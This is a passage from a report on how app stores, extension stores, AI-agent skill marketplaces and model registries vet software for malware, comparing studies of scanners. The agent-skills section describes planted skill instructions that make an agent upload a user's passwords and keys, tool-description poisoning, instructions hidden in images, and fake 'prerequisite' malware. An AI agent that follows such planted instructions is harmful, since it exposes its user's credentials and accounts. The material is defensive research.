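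No equally broad measurement exists for recent years. Google reports that Play Protect identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play in 2025. The 2024 figure was 13 million, according to Slashdot's *Google Stops Malicious Apps With 'AI-Powered Threat Detection' and Continuous Scanning*. Google gives no matching count for malware that users installed from Play.

### How long harmful extensions stayed in the Chrome Web Store

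Chrome extensions are easier to study because Google publishes a reason for some removals. In *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) used a daily archive of the store to find 10,426 extensions that Google removed as malware between July 2020 and May 2023, about 4% of those in their data. Google estimates that less than 1% of extensions contain malware, according to Techzine's *Substantial risk of malicious extensions in Chrome Web Store*. Both figures could be right, since the 4% covers nearly three years and Google's figure describes the store at a single point in time.

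The malicious extensions stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update. Hsu and colleagues consider this a minimum, because an extension may have been harmful before its last update. One called TeleApp stayed for eight and a half years. The extensions had 280 million users in total, counting people once for each extension they installed. Users rated malicious extensions about the same as harmless ones, so complaints in reviews could hardly have replaced inspection.

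*Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024), a larger study, examined Google's decisions more directly, using 366,617 extensions collected over four years and Google's removal labels. It estimated that malware stayed in the store for a median of 282 days after the offending version was released. Of the extensions Google removed for any violation, only 13% were gone within a month and 4% within a week.

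Moreno and colleagues then grouped extensions that behave alike. The groups with at least one extension that Google had taken down contained 100,957 extensions, and 17,021 of these were still available. They classed 86% of the total as near-copies of items that had already failed vetting, and concluded that Google wasn't checking new submissions against its past decisions. Hsu and colleagues found a small example of the same problem. Nine screenshot extensions shared identical background code, but Google removed three of them for policy violations in three different months and left the other six.

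These numbers overstate how much malware Google missed. New-tab pages with changing wallpapers made up 83% of the extensions in the largest groups, and many of them broke a rule against near-duplicates that Google introduced only in June 2021. In a test on 220 pairs of extensions, about 15% of the pairs that the grouping method judged similar were not. Google's malware label isn't fully reliable either. Moreno and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in behaviour between some wallpaper extensions that Google had labelled malware and others that it had removed for lesser violations.

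Antivirus results do little to show whether Google's malware labels are right. VirusTotal had no record of 95% of the 5,647 extensions that Google labelled malware, and antivirus engines detected only about 1% of them. Google may be finding malware that antivirus companies have never examined, or it may be using the label more broadly than they do. Either way, a user who relied on antivirus software instead of Google's review would have been warned about almost none of these extensions.

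Neither study can show what share of harmful extensions Google's review caught before publication, because both exclude the extensions Google rejected. The long lifetimes show only that Google's checks after publication were slow.

### Recent cases on Edge, Chrome and the App Store

Microsoft's browser, Edge, can run most Chrome extensions but has its own store, so researchers can compare two companies' decisions about nearly the same software. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) examined 79 extensions that had been in both stores and that Google had removed from Chrome's as malware. Microsoft had removed 43 of them. Among the rest, the researchers found 11 malicious extensions that were still available in March 2025, with almost 134,000 users. These had stayed on Edge for an average of 551 days after Google removed the Chrome versions, and some had even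 received updates.

In December 2025 the researchers reported the seven that were still malicious and available. Within a day Microsoft confirmed that five were harmful and removed them. Its staff could evidently recognise the malware once someone pointed it out, and they could have learned of it from Google's public removal labels more than a year earlier.

Removal is not always permanent on Chrome either. Chaudhry and colleagues identified 104 extensions that returned to the store and had at some point been labelled as malware by Google. Google removed and reinstated one of them several times between November 2022 and July 2024 without a version change. It removed the extension again that July without publishing a reason and added the malware label only in March 2025. It is unclear whether Google missed the harmful code earlier or changed its mind about what counted as malware.

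Apple recently removed an app called Freecash from the App Store for changing its behaviour after approval, according to iClarified's *Apple Blocked $2.2 Billion in Fraudulent App Store Transactions in 2025* (2026). Extensions can also turn harmful through an update, so even a perfect first review could not catch every harmful extension.

### How much of the protection comes from inspection

The published shares of harmful items don't show whether stores are safer than open registries, because they measure different things. Known malware makes up about 0.2% of new releases on PyPI, an open registry, while 0.6% of app files from Google Play are unwanted and 4% of Chrome extensions are malicious. The Play figure includes annoying advertising, and the Chrome figure covers whole extensions over several years rather than single releases.

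Kotzias and colleagues' comparison within Android is better evidence that a store can reduce risk. Whichever store an app comes from, Android keeps it in a sandbox, separate from other apps' data, and requires it to ask for permission to use sensitive functions. These protections therefore can't easily explain why Google Play did better than its competitors, or why the other stores ranged from 0.7% unwanted files at Amazon to 11.7% at Huawei.

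Inspection is a plausible explanation, and Kotzias and colleagues favour it. But the stores also differ in their identity checks, how quickly they remove bad apps, and the countries and developers they serve. The study can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of inspection. Google reviewed every extension in the Chrome store and still let in near-copies of ones it had taken down, which is a reason not to credit inspection with too much.

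Google credits identity checks with much of its progress on Play, because they make it harder for a banned developer to return under another name. But it introduced them alongside other changes, including mandatory checks before review and new testing requirements, so we can't tell from the fall in banned accounts which of these helped. Apple rejected more than 138,000 developer enrolments in 2025, but nobody knows how many of those developers would have submitted malware.

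Knowing who a publisher is helps only if the store acts on it. Hsu and colleagues found a developer with 1,041 extensions removed for malware and another 434 still in the Chrome Web Store. Moreno and colleagues counted 6,156 publishers with more than one extension taken down, of which 663 still offered suspect extensions. Kotzias and colleagues also describe a company that spread its Android apps over many Play accounts, so some accounts could survive if Google closed the others. An identity check would not have helped in the CamScanner case, because the developers were legitimate.

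Extension permissions limit what harmful code can do even when inspection fails, whereas npm packages have no such limit. Hsu and colleagues' data include two Chrome extensions with identical code. One was malicious, but the harmful part could not run in the other because that extension lacked two of the permissions it needed.

Reviewers also use permissions to decide where to look, so the effect of permissions is hard to separate from the effect of inspection. Malicious extensions typically asked for more permissions than harmless ones, but they tended to list many individual Google addresses instead of requesting access to every website. Hsu and colleagues suspect that the developers wanted to avoid the closer review that the broader request triggers. On Android, Google blocks some installations outright based on the permissions an app requests. In 2025 it blocked 266 million attempts to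 install apps that came from browsers, messaging apps and similar sources and requested permissions often abused for fraud. It has not said how many of those apps were harmful.

The sandbox does not seem to make encounters with unwanted software rare. Kotzias and colleagues found at least one unwanted app on 18.3% of the Android devices over four months. An earlier study of Windows computers at a large company found a rate of 15% over a similar period. The sandbox may still have prevented a great deal of damage, which neither study measured.

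The clearest difference between these stores and a package registry is remote removal. Google can disable a malicious extension in every user's browser, and Play Protect can delete an app from a phone, whereas a registry can withdraw a package but cannot delete copies that developers have already installed. The benefit depends on how soon somebody detects the harm, because a malicious extension can keep stealing data until then. Removed software can also return. In the Android study, nearly 5% of unwanted installs came from backups or transfers from an old phone. No independent study has measured how much harm remote removal prevents.

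A change on Android may soon provide better evidence about identity checks. Google planned to open developer verification in 2026 to developers who distribute apps outside Play. Those apps don't go through Play's review, so a fall in malware among them would suggest that identity checks work without review. Researchers would have to account for improvements in Play Protect, which also scans these apps, and for the rapid growth in the malware it finds outside Play.

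## Vetting skills and tool plugins for AI agents

AI agents usually lack the permission limits that protect Android and Chrome users when review fails. A skill or an MCP server has whatever access the user has granted the agent, often including private files, passwords and messaging accounts. ClawHub began scanning skills only in February 2026, after attackers had published hundreds of malicious ones, and several companies have since released their own scanners. These scanners recognise much of the mass-produced malware but do worse on malicious skills that pass for ordinary tools, and most also flag many harmless skills.

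### What a skill and an MCP server contain

The core of a skill is a text file called SKILL.md, which holds a name, a short description and instructions. The folder around it may also contain scripts, settings files and images. At first the agent sees little more than the name and description. When a request seems to match, the agent loads the full instructions on its own, so the user may never read them. Holzbauer and colleagues found at least one script in 44% of ClawHub skills, far more than Koc and colleagues' figure of about a tenth of skills.

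An agent's model chooses among an MCP server's tools, such as database search or email, by reading their descriptions. Besides putting harmful code in the server, an attacker can therefore put harmful instructions in a tool's description, an attack known as tool poisoning.

According to Snyk, a security company, an OpenClaw skill can reach the command line, the user's files, stored passwords and access keys, and the user's email, Slack and WhatsApp accounts. Before scanning began, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill.

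With that much access, written instructions can do as much damage as code. If a skill directs the agent to upload the user's access keys, a capable agent can work out the commands and run them. The operating system wouldn't normally block them, because the agent has permission to run them. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a skill that claimed to prepare software projects for release. Its instructions had the agent gather every file likely to hold passwords or keys and upload them all to "team shared storage".

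Some harmful skills neither steal data nor install malware. Unit 42 found one on ClawHub that offered advice on banks and brokers. Its instructions required the agent to recommend products through links that earned the publisher a commission, and the publisher could change the products at any time.

Existing defences against prompt injection are little help against harmful skills. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page, and the usual defences separate the user's trusted instructions from untrusted data. A skill consists of instructions the agent is supposed to follow, so a harmful line looks much like the lines around it. A scanner has to check whether each instruction fits the skill's stated purpose.

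### The parts of a skill scanner

The simplest check is signature matching, which compares each file with known malware, as VirusTotal's antivirus engines do. It works well on exact copies but not on newly written malicious instructions.

Code rules search for suspicious patterns, such as a command that downloads and immediately runs a program. Many scanners write these rules in YARA, a format for describing text and byte patterns. Cisco's open-source Skill Scanner also traces how data moves through a skill's scripts. Public rule collections need a lot of cleaning. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) started with 115,209 rules for their own scanner and discarded almost half as duplicates or unusable.

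A language model can read a skill's instructions and compare them with what the skill claims to do. The security firm Trail of Bits reports in *The sorry state of skill distribution* that VirusTotal's reviewer, Code Insight, runs on Gemini 3 Flash and that ClawHub's own reviewer uses GPT-5.5 by default. The firm argues that the cost of running models pushes scanner operators towards weaker ones.

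Running a skill in a sandbox is harder than running a package, because written instructions do nothing until an agent follows them. Truong-Le and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 use each skill for up to five minutes in an isolated environment, with harmless made-up data. They recorded the commands it ran, its network traffic and its changes to files. They told the model to skip anything dangerous and note what it skipped. If the dangerous request came from the skill's text, the scanner counted it as evidence even though nothing harmful had happened. A sandbox can still miss behaviour that depends on a particular input, a real password or a long delay.

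Truong-Le and colleagues measured what each kind of evidence adds by giving it to the same language models and having them judge 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill text only | 54 | 21 |
| Text and rule matches | 28 | 3 |
| Text and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| Text, rule matches and sandbox record | 68 | 5 |

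The sandbox record raised recall and lowered the false positive rate. Rule matches helped only when combined with the sandbox record. Without it, they reduced false alarms but also nearly halved the number of malicious skills caught.

### What the marketplaces scan

ClawHub hosts the skills it lists, while skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly link to developers' files on GitHub. The table combines information from Holzbauer and colleagues, Unit 42 and Trail of Bits.

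| | ClawHub | skills.sh | SkillsDirectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills in March 2026 | 18,412 | 86,800 | 36,109 |
| How skills get in | Publisher logs in with a GitHub account | Site lists a skill once someone installs it with the site's tool | Publisher logs in with a GitHub account, and the site moderates submissions |
| Scanning | VirusTotal and ClawHub's own ClawScan; NVIDIA's tool since June 2026 | Gen, Socket and Snyk | More than 50 rules |

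ClawHub also restricts the types of file a skill may contain, accepting no compiled programs or archives. Trail of Bits considers this a significant obstacle to attackers that takes little away from honest developers. The scanners on skills.sh must handle whatever a GitHub repository contains, and the site has grown to more than a million skills, according to Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*.

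Organisations can manage their own collections of Claude plugins in addition to relying on Anthropic's scan. Trail of Bits recommends such collections over the public marketplaces.

### ClawHub before scanning

In early February 2026, several security companies inspected ClawHub and reported different totals. Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills then available and identified 341 (12%) as malicious. Of these, 335 seemed to come from a single campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. Underhill explains in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (2026) that the skills posed as cryptocurrency wallets, trading bots and YouTube tools. Their documentation told users to first install a "prerequisite" that was actually password-stealing malware. According to Unit 42, Bitdefender put the malicious share at about 17%, while VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds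 of malicious skills within a few days.

Snyk's researchers examined more skills but confirmed far fewer as malicious. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,984 skills and confirmed 76 as malicious, or 1.9%. Their collection included skills that ClawHub had already removed, and they counted a skill again whenever it reappeared under a new name or author, so neither removals nor the treatment of copies can explain the lower number.

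The main reason is probably the amount of manual review. Snyk's scanner found at least one critical problem in 534 skills, or 13.4%, which is close to Koi's share. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted only the 76 cases they had confirmed by hand, and they did not review every flagged skill. Koi had linked nearly all its finds to one campaign, and copies of a known attack are much quicker to classify than unrelated skills. The two companies may also have used different criteria to separate malicious skills from merely risky ones. The 76 is probably a minimum, and some of the 534 were probably harmless skills with poor security practices.

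Even 1.9% is nearly ten times the share of known malware among new releases on PyPI. Reporting the skills didn't always get them removed. Eight of Snyk's 76 were still available when the study came out, and some of these resembled skills other researchers had already described publicly.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also report that their critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. The recall figure is weak evidence of how well the detectors catch malware in general, because the confirmed skills were drawn from those Snyk's scanner had already flagged. The false positive figure comes from a small and unusually reputable sample. With no false alarms among 100 skills, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

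### What got through after scanning began

ClawHub responded to these findings by adding VirusTotal and ClawScan. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five harmful skills that had not been blocked. Two posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and delivered a password stealer. They used the same false prerequisite as more than 300 ClawHavoc skills, yet ClawHub's audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. JFrog had publicly exposed a third in March, but VirusTotal still rated it clean in mid-May. These three should have been among the easier to catch because the attack or the skill itself was already known.

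The remaining two were financial schemes. One was the adviser that steered users towards commission-paying links. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a new coin, so the operator could buy at the lowest price before anyone else. Neither needed malware, so a scanner could only have caught them by identifying who profited from the instructions.

Etteib and colleagues searched a much larger collection of 134,934 skills, three quarters of them from a marketplace called LobeHub and most of the rest from ClawHub. Their detector runs each skill through a small language model and selects the five passages that receive the most attention, meaning the weight the model gives to each part of the text. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then decides whether any of those passages is malicious. The idea is that an instruction must attract a model's attention for an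 agent to follow it. Running the larger model on the selected passages cost about $34 for the whole collection, compared with $76 for running it on every skill in full.

Two of the researchers reviewed 359 skills flagged by this detector or by the full reading. They judged 131 malicious, 80 to be tools for testing or attacking other systems, and 27 harmless. They could not agree on the other 121. The paper's precision of 83% excludes the security tools and the disputed cases. Including them and counting only the confirmed malicious skills as correct would lower it to 36%.

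Of the 131, 82 were disguised as useful tools, and most of these stole passwords and keys or installed malware. The attention-based detector found 68 of the 82, while the same large model found only 37 when given the full text of the skills. Etteib and colleagues think the model missed more this way because pages of harmless documentation dilute the signal.

The collection certainly contained more malicious skills than the 131 found. The detector found 109 of these and the full reading found 81; 59 were found by both. The overlap formula used for package scanners gives a total of about 150, which is probably too low because the same model made the final decision in both methods. In a laboratory test with known answers, the detector caught only 11 of 21 malicious skills at the setting used for the large scan. If it did no better on live skills, the total would be around 210.

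Etteib and colleagues confirmed 48 malicious skills among 30,228 ClawHub skills, or 0.16%. Even if every ClawHub skill flagged in the study were malicious, the share would be only 0.33%. ClawHub's own review put the share at about 0.3% in Koc and colleagues' collection. Koi had found 12% in February, so the marketplace seems to have become much cleaner. Part of the drop came from removing the ClawHavoc skills, and part from the rapid growth in harmless skills. Scanning may have helped by blocking new copies, but these studies can't show how much. They also used different methods, and the attention-based detector does not target scripts, so it could have missed malicious code there.

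VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) describes an analysis of 35,878 skills. Some of the malicious ones hid instructions from reviewers, so a person who reads a skill before installing it can also miss the harmful part.

### Scanners on labelled skills

In November 2026, Truong-Le and colleagues compared existing scanners on the 140 skills they used to test their own scanner. The malicious skills came from two public collections. OSS-Detect-Backdoor, part of Microsoft's OSSGadget, was built for ordinary packages, and the YARA rules were built for malware in general. Of the existing scanners, only Cisco's was designed for skills. The last column is calculated from the study's results and assumes that 3 in 1,000 skills are harmful, roughly the share that ClawHub's own review found.

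| Scanner | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 3 skills in 1,000 are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 33% | 28% | 0.3% |
| YARA rules | 91% | 82% | 0.3% |
| Cisco, without language model | 91% | 55% | 0.5% |
| Cisco, with language model | 85% | 67% | 0.4% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' scanner | 85% | 8% | 3% |

A skill flagged by OSS-Detect-Backdoor or the YARA rules is hardly more likely to be harmful than one picked at random. Harmless skills set off more YARA alerts on average than malicious ones (106 compared with 60). Turning on Cisco's language model made the results worse, but Truong-Le and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3 8B, and a stronger one might have helped.

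The researchers' own scanner did far better, partly because it used much larger models, but it would still raise more than 30 false alarms for each malicious skill it caught on a marketplace like ClawHub. That estimate is rough because it comes from five false alarms among 60 skills, and the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 18%. Many of the skills counted as harmless also came from a curated list that the researchers had not checked for malware, so an apparent false alarm could in principle be a correct detection.

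The scanner may also be too slow. Excluding the sandbox run, it averaged about two and a half minutes per skill on eight high-end graphics processors. If it handled one skill at a time, it could scan about 550 skills a day on that hardware. That would have covered the several hundred new skills that appeared daily in early February, but not ClawHub's daily re-scan of all active skills.

Etteib and colleagues also tested Cisco's scanner, which caught only 10 of their 65 malicious skills (15%), compared with 91% in the November test. SkillSpector, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, caught 13 (20%). Different thresholds probably explain much of the gap. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as malicious if Cisco's standard scanner raised a single alert, and by that rule more than half of the harmless skills were flagged. In Etteib and colleagues' study, Cisco's scanner flagged none of the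 13 harmless skills, which suggests a much higher threshold. The choice of skills also matters. All 65 malicious skills had been flagged by the attention-based detector or its language model, so the detector's 95% recall on them overstates its performance.

Current scanners rarely detect harmful instructions in images. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) presents 36 skill packages with harmful instructions in pictures, such as screenshots that show the agent how to do a task, and reports that five scanners flagged between 2.8% and 11.1% of them. These rates overstate detection, because each scanner flagged exactly as many of the 28 clean packages as of the 36 harmful ones, between one and four, and most of the alerts concerned material that was already in the clean versions. The scanners mainly examine text and code, so they had little chance of finding the added instructions. Agents do process the images,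 and across nine combinations of model and agent software they attempted the harmful action in 43% of trials, with rates from 12% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 82% for GPT-5.6-sol.

Trail of Bits got harmful test skills past every marketplace scanner it tried, usually with less than an hour's work per skill.

### How often scanners agree

Scanners rarely flag the same skills, which limits how useful their combined verdict is without a reliable list of malicious ones. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh: the marketplace's own three, Cisco's, and a reviewer they built on GPT-5.3. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills. For 72% of those, only one scanner raised an alert, and all five agreed on just 33.

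Some of this agreement may be due to chance. The GPT-5.3 reviewer flagged a third of the skills that Cisco's scanner had flagged, but it also flagged 27% of all the skills it examined on the site.

Some of the scanners look for malware and others for careless handling of passwords, so low agreement does not prove that they are wrong. But a marketplace can't treat them as interchangeable. Blocking every skill flagged by at least one of the five scanners would have stopped 31% of the skills in this comparison, while blocking only those flagged by all five would have stopped about 0.1%.

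### Official plugins that look malicious

Ordinary skills do many things that malware also does, so, as with packages, capabilities alone are weak evidence of intent. In a sample of skills examined by the antivirus company ESET, 33% used the internet without restrictions, 23% ran commands and 18% changed files, while fewer than 1% sent collected data to an outside destination.

False alarms affect even plugins from well-known companies. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, ran SkillSpector on the skills that his small firm, Workloft, uses. The scanner advised against installing 15 of them, almost all official plugins from the firm's software suppliers. It raised one prompt injection alert because it matched an example attack quoted in a passage that warned the agent about prompt injection.

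Workloft repeated the exercise in November with 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) reports 276 serious alerts. The firm checked them all and found nothing malicious. Seven pointed to real but harmless weaknesses, and the other 269 were false. In the same trial, SkillSpector blocked nine of ten malicious skills the firm had written as a test. Both trials used SkillSpector without its optional language model, which might have recognised the quoted warnings as warnings.

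A language model can't always determine whether a skill is safe. Anthropic's official skills for Microsoft Office files include a script that makes another program load extra code, a technique attackers also use. Trail of Bits found that Cisco's pattern rules rated this a medium risk, while its language model rated it a low risk because the script included an explanation of its purpose. The low rating was correct, but a malicious publisher could also write a convincing explanation.

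Information from outside the skill is harder for an attacker to fake. Holzbauer and colleagues compared the flagged skills with their source projects, which cleared nearly all of them. Two reviewers then looked at 18 of the projects and judged them all harmless. The automated check costs at most about one cent per skill. An attacker could build a believable project around a malicious skill, but this takes more effort than writing a reassuring comment.

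### Layered scanning or curated collections

Snyk and Trail of Bits draw opposite conclusions from this record. For Snyk, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that marketplaces are growing too fast for people to review everything, so scanning has to be automatic. They want marketplaces to combine fixed rules with language models and to hold any skill with a critical alert until a person has looked at it. Snyk sells security tools, including one of the scanners on skills.sh, but the argument has some independent support. In Truong-Le and colleagues' test, adding rule matches to the sandbox record caught five more malicious skills with no new false alarms. Attackers also have to study and defeat each extra layer.

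Holding skills for review would be laborious but feasible. At 500 new skills a day and the 13.4% alert rate that Snyk measured on ClawHub, reviewers would have to examine 67 skills a day. At ten minutes each, that is about 11 hours of work, enough to occupy one or two people full time. A scanner with Cisco's false positive rate in the November test would flag more than 250 skills a day.

Trail of Bits considers the whole approach mistaken. An attacker can download a scanner, or submit skills to a public one, and keep revising until something passes, so extra layers may do little more than delay an attacker. The firm advises organisations whose agents handle sensitive data to avoid public marketplaces, choose skills from known sources, fix the exact versions and control who can add or update them.

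The evidence supports this advice for a company that needs a few dozen skills. Almost every documented attack on ClawHub relied on a user installing a skill from an unknown publisher, so a company that accepts only known publishers would have avoided most of them. But Trail of Bits, which maintains a curated collection, gives no figures on how often harmful skills get into such collections. Snyk found no critical problems in the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues take as a sign that curation matters. However, those skills were selected by popularity rather than inspection, and the same researchers warn that publishers can inflate download counts.

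Curation can't cover a marketplace with a million skills, and most people will keep using the public sites. Even an imperfect scanner is worth having there if it stops another campaign like ClawHavoc, which used hundreds of skills built to the same pattern. It protects much less against an attacker who carefully prepares a single skill and tests it first. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers have cloned harmless skills and added malicious code later, so curators have to check every update as well as the original skill.

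## Scanning model files for hidden code

Unlike a skill, which is supposed to contain instructions, a model's weights are only numbers. But many models still come in pickle, an older format whose files can run code when opened. Registries scan these files, but the scanners miss some malicious models, and most of their alerts are false. Moving models to a safer format reduces this danger more than improving the scanners does.

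### How opening a file can run code

Pickle is the built-in format for saving objects in Python, the language most people use to work with models. As Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PickleBall* (2025), a pickle file holds a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, such as importing a function or calling it with given values. Python's loader carries them out in order. A harmless model needs these instructions to rebuild its layers, but a malicious file can use them to import a function that runs system commands and call it with a command the attacker has chosen. The command runs with the user's privileges while the model is still loading.

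Pickle spread because it can save almost any Python object. It is also the default format for weights in PyTorch, a leading framework for building models, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*.

Hugging Face released an alternative called safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file contains the weights and a short description of how they are arranged. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for importing or calling a function. Kellas and colleagues consider it secure, citing independent audits. GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers, also stores weights as plain data, but its files carry a text template that attackers can misuse.

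In March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files. Repositories that offered only pickle received more than 400 million downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two shares can't be compared directly because the earlier one covers popular models of any age, but the second suggests that most publishers of new models no longer use pickle. The exceptions include NVIDIA and IBM, and one pickle model from OpenAI had 7.2 million downloads a month.

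### What Hugging Face checks and what users see

Hugging Face scans every upload with a version of the antivirus scanner ClamAV supplied by Cisco. A second program, picklescan, checks the functions a pickle file imports against a list of dangerous ones. The security companies Protect AI and JFrog add their own scans. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) report in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that Hugging Face also searches uploads for passwords and access keys that publishers have left in by mistake.

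Users see a badge beside each scanned file and can open the list of functions a pickle file imports. Hugging Face notes that a file without a badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

Hugging Face doesn't always remove models that its scanners flag. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) lists six malicious models that the scanners had flagged by the spring of 2026. All six were still available in September, including one that collected information about the user's computer and sent it to outside servers.

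According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, its scanner, Guardian, had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025 and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Protect AI does not say how many of these models were harmful. Guardian treats any code that runs when a model is loaded as a risk, whatever its purpose, so the number of flagged models mainly shows how many can run code.

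### How many flagged models are harmful

Independent studies suggest that very few flagged models are malicious. Ali and Case ran four scanners, including picklescan, on 10,000 models. At least one scanner flagged 565 of them, and manual inspection confirmed that eight of those, or about one in 70, were malicious.

Hugging Face's own labels did no better on popular models. Qin and colleagues looked up the labels for 8,859 pickle files: 5,840 were "safe", 2,998 were "caution" and 21 were "unsafe". They inspected the 21 by hand and found them all harmless. Most were image-recognition models whose files use getattr, a common Python function, to rebuild the model. Attackers can use the same function, so picklescan treats it as dangerous. Malicious models are probably rarer among popular repositories than among new uploads, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings in this sample.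 But the "caution" label covered a third of the files, so it gives users little to act on.

JFrog says its scanner removes 96% of the false positives that other scanners raise on Hugging Face, because it analyses what embedded code does and not just whether it is present. JFrog also says it found 25 previously unidentified malicious models. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and neither Ali and Case nor Qin and colleagues tested the scanner.

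Hugging Face's scanners also miss malicious models. Ali and Case's detector, ModelShield, which runs each model in a sandbox, found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face in six weeks of spring 2026. Hugging Face had flagged six of these and part of a seventh, and missed 34. It probably catches a larger share of real attacks, because most of the 41 were demonstrations by security researchers, many of them designed to get past scanners. Only two were genuine malware, and Hugging Face had flagged one. The other opened a connection that let an attacker control the user's computer. It stayed up for three days and had 108 downloads when ModelShield detected it.

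Ali and Case kept scanning until August and found two more real attacks, for a total of four in about 329,000 models. ModelShield can miss attacks, so the true number may be higher. At the observed rate of about one attack in 80,000 models, a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of models would raise about 800 false alarms for each real attack it caught.

### When the scanner and the loader read a file differently

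In January 2025, ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that picklescan had not flagged. It reported the following month that picklescan checked whether a file was valid before searching it for dangerous functions. Python's loader makes no such check and runs instructions as it reaches them. The two files were faulty, but the harmful instructions came before the fault, so the loader would run the attacker's code before reporting an error.

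Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and changed picklescan. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the method than an attack on real users.

The correction fixed one difference between scanner and loader, but others remain. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on seven models packaged in ways that the usual software can open, and none of the scanners could examine any of them. A scanner has to handle every way that every framework opens a file, including old and rarely used methods, and the frameworks keep changing.

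### Forbidden functions and permitted functions

Picklescan relies largely on a list of forbidden functions. Such a list is never complete because Python and its add-on libraries contain many functions that can run a command indirectly. A longer list catches more attacks but also flags more harmless models, as with getattr.

A restricted loader allows a model file to call only listed functions. PyTorch has included one since 2022 and has used it by default since version 2.6. Its list is short and suits models made with PyTorch alone. PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list for each library by analysing the library's source code to work out which functions a genuine model of that type needs. It then blocks all others during loading.

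The table compares the two approaches and ModelShield on the same 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. The results come from Kellas and colleagues and from Ali and Case.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught or blocked, of 84 | Harmless models flagged or blocked, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 75 | 16 |
| Picklescan | Forbidden functions | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden functions and known flaws | 82 | 91 |
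| PyTorch's restricted loader | One permitted list | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | A permitted list for each library | 84 | 51 |
| ModelShield | Watching the model run | 47 | 0 |

Both restricted loaders blocked every malicious model, but PickleBall broke 20% of the harmless ones and PyTorch's loader broke 38%. (One of the 84 "malicious" models later turned out to be harmless, which barely affects the comparison.)

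The failures are concentrated in a few libraries. PyTorch's loader opened every model from 12 of the 16 libraries in the test and none from the other four. Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 came from two versions of YOLO, an image-recognition library, mostly because its models refer to the same function by different names, which better engineering could fix. The test set also has unusually many YOLO models. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, PyTorch's loader would have refused at least one model in 15.4% of repositories.

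The perfect score against malicious models also warrants some caution. None of those models was designed to defeat a restricted loader, and an attacker might be able to do harm by combining permitted functions, though Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack.

If a permitted list is too short, the model doesn't load and the user knows at once, whereas a gap in a forbidden list lets an attack succeed and the user may never find out. However, people switch the protection off when it stops their models from loading. The developers of flair, a text-analysis library, disabled PyTorch's restricted loader for this reason, so their users have to rely on scanners again.

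A scanner that permits only listed functions works badly if the list is too strict. In Qin and colleagues' test, Fickling, which Trail of Bits describes in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), flagged 99.5% of the harmless models because its default list allows only a few basic functions.

### How much better scanners can get

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, lets the usual framework open the file, which avoids the problem that ReversingLabs exposed. It intercepts the pickle instructions before they run, records what they would do and uses a language model to check whether this looks like normal loading. In a test on 92 malicious and 959 harmless models, DITTO caught all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged about seven harmless ones (0.7%). In the same test, Picklescan wrongly flagged 28.7% of the harmless models it could read.

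DITTO's accuracy depends on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1 nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, mainly harmless demonstrations of an attack. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. If one pickle file in 1,000 were malicious, only about one alert in eight would be correct, even at a false positive rate of 0.7%. DITTO takes about four seconds per model, which is fast enough for a registry to run.

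ModelShield had no false alarms in its test because it flags a model only after the model does something harmful. It missed 37 malicious models, but 23 of those ran without doing any damage, for example by only printing a message. Others needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked. Like other sandboxes, ModelShield could also miss an attack triggered only by a particular input or date.

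### The case for changing the format

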